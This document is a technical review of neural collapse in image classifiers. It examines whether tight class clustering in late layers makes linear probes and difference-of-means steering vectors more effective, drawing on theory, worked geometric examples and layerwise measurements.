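# Does class clustering in late layers make networks easier to interpret and steer?

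## Class clustering, probes and steering vectors: the proposed link

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of neural networks that sort inputs into classes. The network's internal responses to different pictures of cats become almost identical, while its responses to cats, trucks and ships move as far apart as possible. Some researchers expect this to make it easier to find out what information a network has extracted from an input, or to change what the network does with it. If every concept had its own tight cluster, one could detect a concept by checking which cluster the response falls in, and add a concept by moving the response towards that concept's cluster. Researchers disagree about whether real networks behave this way, and for which concepts.

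Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, called its activations. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so ten thousand images give ten thousand points at every layer. The last stage of a classifier has a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c for each class c. It computes the score ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c from the last-layer activation h and picks the class with the highest score. This stage can only divide the space with flat boundaries, so the earlier layers have to arrange the activations so that flat boundaries can separate the classes. One such arrangement is class clustering, in which activations of the same class gather around their class mean (the average activation of all examples of the class at that layer), with neural collapse as the extreme case.

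### The four parts of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave the extreme case its name. They trained 480 image classifiers, of three architectures, on seven standard datasets, and kept going long after the networks had all but stopped misclassifying their training images. One might expect little to happen in this terminal phase. But the last-layer activations went on moving, and towards much the same arrangement across networks and datasets. It has four parts:

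- NC1, variability collapse: the variance within each class shrinks towards zero, so that every training image of a class ends up at its class mean.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF): seen from the average of all classes, the class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, the largest one possible.
- NC3, self-duality: the weight vector w_c of each class lines up with the mean of that class, up to a common scale.
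- NC4, nearest class mean: the classifier's decision comes down to picking the class whose mean lies closest to h.

The angle between class means in NC2 has cosine −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. Two class means therefore point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the angles are almost right angles. Papyan and colleagues proved that if activations satisfy NC1 and NC2, an optimal classifier on top of them must also satisfy NC3 and NC4.

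Training stops before the activations reach this limit, so one needs a measure of how close they have come. For NC1, Papyan and colleagues used

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how activations scatter around their own class mean, and Σ_B is the between-class covariance matrix, which measures how the class means scatter around the global mean. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which is used when a matrix has no inverse, and the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula in effect divides the scatter within classes (noise) by the scatter between them (signal), and it falls to 0 as the activations in each class collapse to their mean.

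A simpler ratio comes from Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. Their class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) compares two classes at a time:

CDNV = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2 ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

The μ's are the two class means, and each Var is the average squared distance of an activation from its class mean. Averaging the CDNV over all pairs of classes gives a value for the whole network. The CDNV needs no pseudoinverse, and *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends it as the alternative that takes less computation.

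Galanti and colleagues regard their definition, based on the CDNV, as essentially the same as the original one, based on NC1. Both measures are 0 at full collapse, but they can differ a good deal before then. For example, two classes might have activations that spread with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions, and means that lie 10 apart. The variance of each class and the squared distance between the means are then both 100, so the CDNV is 1, which suggests hardly any clustering. NC1 counts only the spread along the line through the two means, and is 0.02. If the activations are normally distributed, a flat boundary halfway between the means misclassifies about three in ten million. A high CDNV is therefore poor evidence that two classes are hard to separate. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) similarly requires collapse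 only along the directions that distinguish the classes.

### Training data, new data and a misleading namesake

Papyan and colleagues measured variance on training images, but anyone who wants to interpret or steer a network also cares about inputs it has not seen before, for which the evidence is less clear. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) distinguished collapse on training data from collapse on new data, which earlier work had often conflated. Collapse on training data means that every training example converges to a single point for its class as training continues indefinitely. Collapse on new data has a weak form, in which each new example lands on one of those points but perhaps the wrong one, and a strong form, in which it lands on the right one. They consider the strong form hopeless because it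 would have to hold for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would classify as well as any classifier could. The weak form is possible in principle. In their experiments on five image datasets, training variance collapsed in many but not all settings, while variance on test images never became negligible.

Galanti and colleagues had concluded that collapse carries over to new samples, which seems to contradict Hui and colleagues. They proved an upper bound on the CDNV of new examples that combines the CDNV on the training data with correction terms that typically shrink as each class gains training examples. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) also reports that, as training proceeds, the CDNV falls for both training and test images. The disagreement is mostly about the word "collapse". Hui and colleagues require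 the variance to vanish at a fixed training-set size, while Galanti and colleagues show that it decreases. Both are probably right, since new examples of a class gather loosely around the class mean without collapsing onto it.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that inspecting the visual cortex and the feature layers of deep networks does not support the idea that each class shrinks to a point. This may matter less than it seems for probing and steering, because loose clusters can be perfectly separable, as the example with 100 directions shows. But arguments that assume exact collapse still need checking against networks that only approach it.

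Neural collapse removes the spread within classes but keeps the class means apart, whereas representation collapse shrinks the activations of all inputs to nearly the same point, whatever their class. In representation collapse, the CDNV is uninformative because its numerator and denominator are both near zero. The risk is greatest in self-supervised training, where the network learns without labels, often by giving similar activations to two altered copies of an image. The network can fully meet that objective by sending every image to one point, but the activations are then useless. One remedy is a penalty on any dimension whose standard deviation drops below a set floor, which *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) adapts from a self-supervised method called VICReg.

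### Reading with probes, writing with steering vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that tests whether a concept is present in a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced it under that name. To train a probe, researchers keep the network's weights fixed, run labelled examples through it and record the activations h at a chosen layer. They then fit a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), that predicts the label from h alone (the softmax turns scores into probabilities), and check its accuracy on examples not used for fitting. Alain and Bengio mostly predicted the classes their networks had been trained on, but they pointed out that the labels can be anything. For example, researchers can probe a network trained only to name animals for whether a photograph shows snow. If the probe succeeds, the concept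 is linearly separable at that layer, meaning a flat boundary divides the activations with the concept from those without it.

Testing probes on held-out examples is essential. When there are more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can divide almost any set of points in almost any way, so a probe's accuracy on the examples used to fit it is uninformative. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), all 148 concepts studied were perfectly separable on the samples used to fit the probes.

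A steering vector alters the activation, where a probe only reads it. The common recipe starts with pairs of inputs, one that shows the concept and one that does not. One records the activations of both at some layer, a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ for pair i, and averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

This v is the difference-of-means direction, which points from the mean activation without the concept to the mean activation with it. To steer the model on a new input, one replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed the vector from a single pair of opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) later used the mean difference instead and added it at every position after the user's prompt. The averaged version is still widely used.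 For example, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) builds it from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the target behaviour and one without. Steerability is how much and how reliably the output shifts as α grows.

Probes and steering vectors both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch connected this idea to measuring concepts with probes and to intervening on activations. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, so they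 recommend stating the claim for one concept, one layer, one model and one dataset at a time. They illustrate this with a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "white stone" and "black stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, whereas probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The hypothesis doesn't require clusters, because a concept can shift activations along one direction while they stay widely scattered in all others. Class clustering may, however, explain why such directions exist and why some are cleaner than others.

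### The claim and its three links

The suggestion that collapse helps interpretability goes back to the paper that named it, in which Papyan and colleagues credit the geometry with "better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability". They tested the first two but ran no experiment on interpretability. Between the first epoch (one pass through the training data) without training errors and the last epoch, test accuracy rose by a median of about 0.35 percentage points, though on ImageNet it fell for two of the three networks. Fooling the networks with altered images also took larger alterations by the end. For interpretability, they offer the simplicity of the classifier instead of an experiment. Once its weights match its class means and it picks the nearest mean, anyone can state its rule in a sentence. That makes the final step easy to understand, but it doesn't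 establish whether a person can read anything besides the class out of the activations.

Later work has stretched the claim to cover exactly that, most openly Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, who use neural collapse as a metric of interpretability in networks that forecast the movement of traffic. Spelled out, the argument is a chain with three links:

1. Clustering makes concepts linearly separable.
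2. Linear probes can read concepts that are linearly separable.
3. Steering vectors can change concepts that probes can read.

The link from separability to probing holds almost by definition, because fitting a linear probe means searching for a flat boundary between the classes. The only risk is that the boundary it finds fails on new data. The argument therefore depends mainly on the other two links.

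A successful probe does not guarantee successful steering. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use. A probe shows that a concept is readable at some layer, but if later layers don't use it, pushing along that direction does nothing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) also point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. Multiplying one coordinate of the activations by ten and adjusting the next layer to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged. But a steering vector computed as a difference of means grows tenfold in that coordinate, while the probe's weight must shrink to a tenth to give the same reading. Without a further assumption about the geometry, the probe's weights therefore do not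 give the direction that changes the concept.

Neural collapse is the best reason to expect a link between clustering, probes and steering vectors. Under its third property, NC3, the classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean activation. The direction the classifier uses to distinguish trucks from cats is therefore also the direction that moves an activation from the cat mean to the truck mean. If a cat example's activation has fully collapsed to the cat mean, adding the truck mean minus the cat mean gives exactly the truck mean, which the classifier labels as a truck.

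However, the theory that predicts linear structure covers only the last layer, and people who steer language models mostly work at other layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, probing and steering tended to work best at intermediate layers (the 15th, in one 28-layer model). They list the reason for this as an open problem.

The case also covers only the training classes, and the concepts people care about are often different. Collapse does little harm to a concept that combines whole classes, such as "vehicle" for cars and trucks, because every car and every truck still sits at a known point. It does more harm to concepts that divide a class. Hui and colleagues imagine ten kinds of image sorted into two training classes, animals and objects, with five kinds in each. If every image lands on one of two points, the five kinds within a class become identical, so no classifier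 that works from those points can name the right kind more than 20% of the time. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the same outcome as an encoder that maps each class to a single code word. On this view, collapse makes the label very easy to read by removing all other information. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining vision models, treats neural collapse as an obstacle because it merges sub-concepts in the late layers, and recommends extracting them from an earlier layer.

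The 20% ceiling assumes exact collapse on new data, which Hui and colleagues did not observe. Real networks keep some variation within each class, and *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) found that this small variation can still carry finer distinctions that the labels left out.

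## What the mathematics guarantees

If activations collapse completely, one can prove much of the argument for probing and steering. The proofs use a simplified model of training that leaves out the inputs, which limits what they can show about concepts.

### Collapse from the labels alone

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed the simplification, called the unconstrained features model. It treats the last-layer activation of each training image as a list of numbers that training can set freely, whereas in a real network the activation depends on the image and on the weights of every earlier layer. The usual justification is that a large network is flexible enough to map its training images to almost any activations. The model also covers many architectures because it leaves out the earlier layers, as Kothapalli (2022) explains in *Neural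 Collapse*.

Training in this model means choosing the activations h_i, the class weights W and the offsets b to minimise

(1/N) Σ ℓ(W h_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) ‖H‖² + (λ_b/2) ‖b‖²

N is the number of training examples, y_i is the label of example i, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the right class gets a high probability. The formula includes all the activations, collected in H, but not the images. The λ terms penalise large values, much as weight decay does in ordinary training.

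With W and b fixed, the part of the formula that involves one cat's activation depends only on that activation and the label "cat", so it is the same function for every cat. That function is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl) and has a single lowest point. Every cat's activation ends up there, which is why the variance within each class vanishes.

The arrangement of the class means is harder to establish. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* that the class means form a simplex ETF at every optimum if all classes have equally many examples and the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. At the optimum, each activation equals the weight vector of its class times √(λ_W/(λ_H n)), where n is the number of examples per class. They also showed that, with more dimensions than classes, every point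 where the gradient is zero is either optimal or has a direction in which the loss decreases, so there are no suboptimal local minima for training to settle in.

If the labels alone cause collapse, it should occur even when they are meaningless. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by giving every training image a random label. Sufficiently wide networks memorised the labels, and their activations still collapsed into ten clusters, each containing a mix of frogs, ships and aeroplanes. Collapse therefore makes the labelled classes linearly separable on the training data whether or not the labels mean anything, so tight clusters are not evidence that a network has found a category people would recognise.

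The model also can't predict what activations a new image will produce, since it has no inputs. Zhu and colleagues trained the same architecture with three different optimisation algorithms. All three produced collapse on the training images, but accuracy on test images differed notably. Many different networks can give the same collapsed activations on the training set and different activations on all other images.

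Later theory includes some of what earlier work left out. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises proofs that certain residual networks and transformers approximately collapse at their optima, and that the approximation improves with depth. Work on shallow networks that accounts for the data found that the conditions for collapse depend on the data's signal-to-noise ratio. When the signal is weak, a network can collapse and still generalise poorly.

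### One direction for reading and steering

Under full collapse, a probe that distinguishes cats from trucks has only two points to separate, μ_cat and μ_truck. Many flat boundaries separate them with perfect accuracy. A probe with a penalty on large weights learns the boundary perpendicular to the line through both points, so its weights point along the difference of means, μ_truck − μ_cat. By self-duality (NC3), w_truck − w_cat points in the same direction.

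At least in the collapsed case, this answers the objection from Yao and colleagues that a probe's weights need not give a steering direction. Their rescaling of a coordinate of the activations leaves every prediction unchanged. But the penalties on ‖W‖² and ‖H‖² add an assumption about geometry that the network alone lacks, and rescaling changes those penalties, so the original and rescaled versions are no longer equally good solutions.

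In practice, training usually penalises the weights of all layers but not the activations. Zhu and colleagues compared this with penalising activations and found similar collapse. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.9% with the penalty on activations and 78.4% with the usual one.

The effect of steering from one class to another is easy to calculate. Choose the scale so that all class means have length 1 and the weight vectors equal the class means, and add α(μ_truck − μ_cat) to a cat. With C classes, the scores are:

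- cat: 1 − αC/(C − 1)
- truck: −1/(C − 1) + αC/(C − 1)
- every other class: −1/(C − 1), whatever the value of α

The cat and truck scores are equal at α = 1/2, and at α = 1 the activation is exactly the truck mean. Steering from cat to truck doesn't change the other scores, because each of the other class means forms the same angle with the cat mean as with the truck mean. The same holds for any two trained classes.

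### A four-class example

People who probe and steer networks often care about broader concepts than a single class. The simplest case has four classes, cat, dog, truck and ship, in a simplex ETF. It fits into three dimensions:

- cat: (1, 1, 1)/√3
- dog: (1, −1, −1)/√3
- truck: (−1, 1, −1)/√3
- ship: (−1, −1, 1)/√3

Each vector has length 1, and every pair has cosine −1/3. The first coordinate is positive for the animals and negative for the vehicles, so a probe can identify vehicles perfectly from that coordinate alone. The second coordinate separates {cat, truck} from {dog, ship} by the same distance, and the third does the same for {cat, ship} and {dog, truck}. These are the only three ways to divide four classes into two pairs. Only the split between animals and vehicles is meaningful, and nothing in the geometry distinguishes it from the other two.

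With more classes, a flat boundary can still split the corners of a simplex into any two groups, and by symmetry it separates equally well for all splits with the same group sizes. Ten classes allow 126 splits into two groups of five. If a probe on fully collapsed activations separates five animal classes from five object classes, a probe trained on any of the other 125 splits would do equally well, so the first probe's success doesn't show that the network represents animals as a group. A network that represented cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks would have to depart from the simplex.

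An experiment by Zhu and colleagues also supports this. They fixed the last layer's weights to a simplex ETF before training, without regard to which classes resemble each other, and trained only the rest of the network. These networks reached the same accuracy as ones that learned their last layer.

Steering with a broad concept works less cleanly than reading it. The mean of the two animals is (1, 0, 0)/√3 and the mean of the two vehicles is (−1, 0, 0)/√3. The vector from animal to vehicle is therefore (−2, 0, 0)/√3. The table gives the scores after adding different vectors to a cat.

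| Activation | cat | dog | truck | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat mean | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| cat + (truck − cat) | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| cat + (vehicle − animal) | 1/3 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| cat + 2 × (vehicle − animal) | −1/3 | −5/3 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the concept vector once leaves cat, truck and ship tied at 1/3. The steered activation is (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which is opposite the dog mean and equally far from the other three. No training example produces an activation there. Doubling the vector puts truck and ship ahead, tied at 1. The tie is reasonable, since "vehicle" doesn't specify which vehicle. But it means that a perfect probe for a concept doesn't give a vector that turns one normal activation into another. The vector for the meaningless group {cat, truck} would work exactly as well, so successful steering is no better evidence of a meaningful concept than successful probing.

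The problem grows with the number of classes. If C classes split into two equal halves, the vector between the means of the halves has length 2/√(C − 1), because the class means within each half largely cancel out. Steering has to multiply this vector by C/4 before the classes in the target half score as high as the original class. That factor is 2.5 for ten classes and 250 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, the activation has to move about 16 times the length of a class mean. The gap that a probe relies on also narrows, to 0.06, compared with 1.4 between two individual classes. A gap of any size is enough if the clusters are points, but a little remaining spread could make a broad concept hard to detect long before it makes individual classes hard to tell apart.

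All this assumes that training reaches the simplex. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies models in which several linear layers, instead of one, follow the free activations. With at least three such layers and at least four classes, neural collapse is still a local optimum but not the best solution. Arrangements that use fewer dimensions shrink less as they pass through the layers, so they produce larger scores with weights of the same size. Among solutions that satisfy some symmetry conditions, the best arrangement spaces the class means evenly around a circle as the number of layers grows without limit.

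The four classes form a square on that circle. A straight line can separate two neighbouring corners from the other two, but not two opposite corners from the other two. The order of the classes around the circle is arbitrary, and in one of the three possible orders cat and dog are on opposite corners. No linear probe can then read "animal", although the network still identifies all four classes correctly. Whether a linear probe can read any grouping therefore depends on which form of clustering the network reaches. Garrod and colleagues also show that random starting weights push sufficiently wide networks towards the simplex early in training, which may be why neural collapse is so common in practice.

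### Separability without collapse

Collapse into a simplex is sufficient for linear separability but not necessary. Hui and colleagues point out that two networks can have identical decision boundaries even if only one of them collapses. Their practical example is networks trained for less than one full pass through a very large dataset, which never fit all their training data closely enough to collapse but can perform as well as networks that collapse.

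The earlier example of two normally distributed classes with means 10 apart becomes more extreme in 1,000 dimensions. The standard deviation is still 1 in every direction, but the total variance of each class is now 1,000, so the CDNV rises from 1 to 10. The clusters look very diffuse, with a typical example about 32 units from its own class mean, more than three times the distance between the two means.

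But an example is misclassified only if its noise along the line between the means exceeds 5, which is five standard deviations, so the error rate is still about three in ten million. The 900 extra dimensions raise the CDNV tenfold without moving any example closer to the boundary.

The directional CDNV counts only the variance along the line between the class means, and it is 1/100 here. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that when noise is equal in all d directions, the directional CDNV is the ordinary CDNV divided by d.

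A low CDNV does guarantee separability, and one can say how much. Take two classes with equal variance, means a distance D apart, and CDNV V, so that each class has variance VD². Cantelli's inequality states that a quantity with mean 0 and variance σ² exceeds t with probability at most σ²/(σ² + t²). An example crosses the halfway boundary when its noise along the line exceeds D/2, and the variance along that line can't be more than the total, VD². Substituting both gives

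error ≤ VD² / (VD² + D²/4) = V / (V + 1/4)

The error is at most 3.8% for V = 0.01 and 29% for V = 0.1, whatever the shape of the clusters. The bound rises to 50% at V = 1/4, which is no better than a coin toss, and to 98% in the 1,000-dimensional example. The CDNV is therefore informative only when it is low.

The bound becomes much tighter if V is the directional CDNV. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* proves this version and shows that improving it requires more information about the shape of the clusters. In the 1,000-dimensional example, it limits the error to 3.8%, which is still far above the true error for normal noise.

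In the worst case, about 96% of a class's examples lie slightly farther from the boundary than the class mean, and the remaining 4% lie right on the boundary. Real classes might look somewhat like this if they contain a small, unusual subgroup, so the figure of three in ten million depends heavily on the assumption of normal noise.

### How spread blurs an estimated direction

The 1,000-dimensional example, where spread within classes seems harmless, assumes that we already know the class means. In practice, we have to estimate them from examples. Galanti and colleagues bounded the error of a classifier that picks the nearest estimated mean, using n examples per class. For two classes whose activations spread equally in all directions, the error is at most 16V(1/d + 1/n). Increasing the dimension d shrinks only the 1/d term, so reducing the 1/n term requires more examples.

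The same difficulty affects steering vectors. Suppose one estimates the difference-of-means direction from n independent examples with the concept and n without. Each estimated mean is off by a random error whose average squared length is the variance of that side divided by n. The estimated vector is therefore the true one, of length D, plus an error with average squared length (Var₁ + Var₂)/n. If the noise spreads over many dimensions, nearly all of the error is at right angles to the true vector, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the angle between the two:

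cos² ≈ D² / (D² + (Var₁ + Var₂)/n) = 1 / (1 + 1/(nS)), with S = D² / (Var₁ + Var₂)

S is a signal-to-noise ratio equal to 1/(2V), where V is the CDNV. In the 1,000-dimensional example, S is 0.05, so the cosine is about 0.91 with 100 examples per side and 0.58 with 10. For two tight clusters with a CDNV of 0.01, S is 50, and a single example per side gives a cosine of 0.99. Clustering therefore helps even for concepts that are separable without it, because it greatly reduces the number of examples needed to find their directions.

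A poorly estimated direction harms steering more than probing. With 10 examples per class, adding the estimated vector moves an activation the full 10 units towards the other class, but also about 14 units sideways, in a direction unrelated to the concept. A probe that uses the same vector still misclassifies only about two examples in a thousand, because the classes are 5.8 standard deviations apart along it. Someone who checked only the probe's accuracy would conclude that the direction was excellent, even though most of the steering vector's length would be noise.

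The effect of the sideways push depends on what comes after it. At the last layer of a classifier with few classes, most of the push falls in directions that don't affect the scores. At an earlier layer, it may change what the rest of the network does in ways that are hard to predict. Whether S indicates how well steering works in practice therefore has to be tested by experiment.

The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. Matched pairs, such as two responses to the same prompt, can give a more accurate estimate than the formula predicts, because variation that both members share cancels out in the difference. Adding examples does not remove systematic bias, however. If the angry texts are also shorter than the calm ones, the estimated vector will converge on a mixture of anger and brevity.

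### Features the labels leave out

So far, every concept in the collapsed case has been a training class or a group of classes. Full collapse on new images would limit how well we can recover concepts that divide a class. For ten kinds of image trained as two classes of five, Hui and colleagues derived a maximum accuracy of 20% at identifying the original kinds. Whether new images do collapse fully is a question for experiments.

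The ceiling holds even if some images are mapped to the wrong point, so it applies to the weak form of collapse as well as the strong one. A more powerful, non-linear probe wouldn't help, because a classifier that receives only two different inputs can output at most two of the ten kinds.

Steering fails for the same reason. If birds and frogs are both in the "animal" class, their mean activations are identical, so the difference-of-means vector between them is zero.

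A concept that merely correlates with the training classes is more deceptive, because the vector isn't zero. Return to the four classes, and suppose someone looks for a "snow" direction in the collapsed activations. Of the snowy photographs, 70% show dogs and 10% show each of the other classes, while the photographs without snow divide evenly among the four. The mean with snow minus the mean without it is

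0.45 μ_dog − 0.15 (μ_cat + μ_truck + μ_ship) = 0.6 μ_dog

since the four class means add up to zero. On an even mix of snowy and snowless photographs, a probe could reach 72.5% accuracy by answering "snow" for every dog. Adding enough of the "snow" vector to a cat would make the network answer "dog".

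## Measurements across the layers of image classifiers

The theory of neural collapse mostly concerns the last layer, but researchers can fit probes and measure clustering at every layer of a trained network. In image classifiers, separability and clustering usually both increase with depth, though separability levels off first. For concepts outside the training labels, the measurements follow a different trend and can fall in the later layers.

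### Separability of the training labels

Alain and Bengio measured how well probes could predict the training labels at different depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet. They reduced each channel of the activations to a single number per image and fitted a probe after each of the network's 16 blocks. On validation images, the probe's error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It fell at every block except one, where it rose by one percentage point.

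Most of this improvement does not come from the larger number of channels in later blocks, though some of it could, since a probe with more inputs has more ways to divide the data. The number of channels doubles three times, from 256 to 2,048, but the error barely changed at the first two doublings, and it fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

The training loss acts directly only on the last layer, so separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Separability can increase from one layer to the next, even though no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, because a probe measures how much of the information a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from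 the photograph.

Some of this usability requires no training. Alain and Bengio found that untrained, random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* reports that training on ImageNet increases class separability across the layers of two older architectures, AlexNet and VGG-16.

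Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, studied which operations inside a layer can produce the gain. A typical layer multiplies the activations by a matrix M, adds an offset, then applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If the multiplication loses no dimensions, a probe can undo it by adjusting its weights, so the same divisions of the data remain possible. If it loses dimensions, some divisions may disappear but no new ones appear. Any gain on a fixed set of examples must therefore come from the non-linear step.

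Their measure counts how many examples of other classes fall on the wrong side of the best boundary that keeps every example of one class on the right side. If the best boundary for 100 cats also puts 20 dogs on the cats' side, the score is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. Wei and colleagues derived conditions that guarantee the non-linear step raises this score. Without those conditions, the step can undo a separation that earlier layers achieved.

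### Clustering from layer to layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found that clustering can increase with depth in a remarkably regular way. Their measure, D, is the NC1 formula of Papyan and colleagues without the division by the number of classes, so lower values mean tighter clusters. They trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and found

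D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0

D_0 is the value for the raw images, D_l is the value after l layers, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, so each layer reduces D by the same percentage. Across three depths and three training algorithms, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, which halves D about every three and a half layers and leaves about 2% of it after 19 layers.

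The regularity develops during training. In an untrained network, D may rise from layer to layer. The lower layers improve first, and then the upper ones catch up. In the 20-layer network, the regularity began to emerge after about 100 passes through the data. It generally appears before neural collapse.

He and Su found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with unequal class sizes and in several convolutional networks. It disappeared when they left out batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training. In residual networks, whose layers come in blocks with shortcuts around them, it held from block to block but not from layer to layer. It did not appear to hold in BERT, a language model. These exceptions make "law" a strong word for the pattern. The measurements also use training images, which cluster more tightly than new ones.

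Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found a looser version of this trend across various architectures and datasets. Most intermediate layers showed some collapse, and deeper layers typically showed more.

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for all four parts of neural collapse below the last layer. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN). They counted a layer as collapsed if less than about a fifth of its total variance was within classes. In networks that collapsed at the last layer, they found that collapse began at an earlier layer and held in every layer after it.

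A fifth is a lenient threshold. For ten classes whose means are equally far apart, it corresponds to a CDNV of about 0.11, at which Cantelli's inequality still allows an error of 31% between two classes. Picking the nearest class mean in a collapsed layer was about as accurate as the whole network, which is better evidence of separability.

The simplex arrangement was clearest near the output and less regular in the earlier collapsed layers, especially in convolutional networks. Calculations that assume equal angles between class means, such as those for steering from cat to truck, may therefore apply only to the last few layers.

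Rangamani and colleagues also tested whether the collapsed layers need training. In ten-layer networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fixed the weights of layers 7 to 10 to simplex ETFs and trained only the layers below. Accuracy did not fall, but it did when they also fixed lower layers. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* extends the work to networks that predict quantities instead of classes. In these networks, the activations in collapsed layers lie in a subspace that corresponds to the target dimension.

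### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *The Tunnel Effect* that the later layers of many classifiers compress the activations but hardly improve accuracy. They called these layers the tunnel, which starts where a probe for the training labels first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. They tested three types of network on three sets of small photographs, two with 10 classes and one, CIFAR-100, with 100.

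| Network | Layers | Training data | Tunnel starts at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 |

Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened the tunnel, which still started at layer 4. Training on more classes shortened it, while training on more images of the same number of classes made little difference. In VGG-19, clusters kept shrinking and moving apart throughout the tunnel. The effective number of dimensions of the activations fell to about the number of classes.

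This is compatible with He and Su's finding that every layer contributes equally, because they measured clustering, while the tunnel is defined by accuracy. Suppose two classes have normally distributed noise and D is 1 at some layer. A flat boundary halfway between the means then misclassifies 16% of examples. If D halves every three and a half layers, the error falls to 7.9%, then 2.3%, 0.23% and 0.003%. The first seven layers improve accuracy by about 14 percentage points and the next seven by about 2, although D shrinks by the same factor in both. A network can therefore keep clustering its classes more tightly long after they are almost perfectly separable.

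When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers of a trained network to their weights from before training, the network performed significantly worse. But shorter networks trained from scratch performed about as well as the originals, as long as they had roughly as many layers as the originals had before the tunnel.

Garrod and colleagues found that arrangements with fewer dimensions have an advantage, which may help to explain the compression. This advantage can be large. In a model with ten classes and four linear layers after the free activations, the simplex produces scores about 5% as large as those of a comparable two-dimensional arrangement with weights of the same size. When Garrod and colleagues added layers in simulations of such models, the scores occupied fewer dimensions.

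### Where classes from other datasets are easiest to read

Masarczyk and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes at each layer for ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen. In most experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell. When they kept the training data the same and tried several sets of new classes, the fall always began around layer 7. Accuracy probably falls because the tunnel removes differences that don't help distinguish the ten training classes, including some that would distinguish the new ones.

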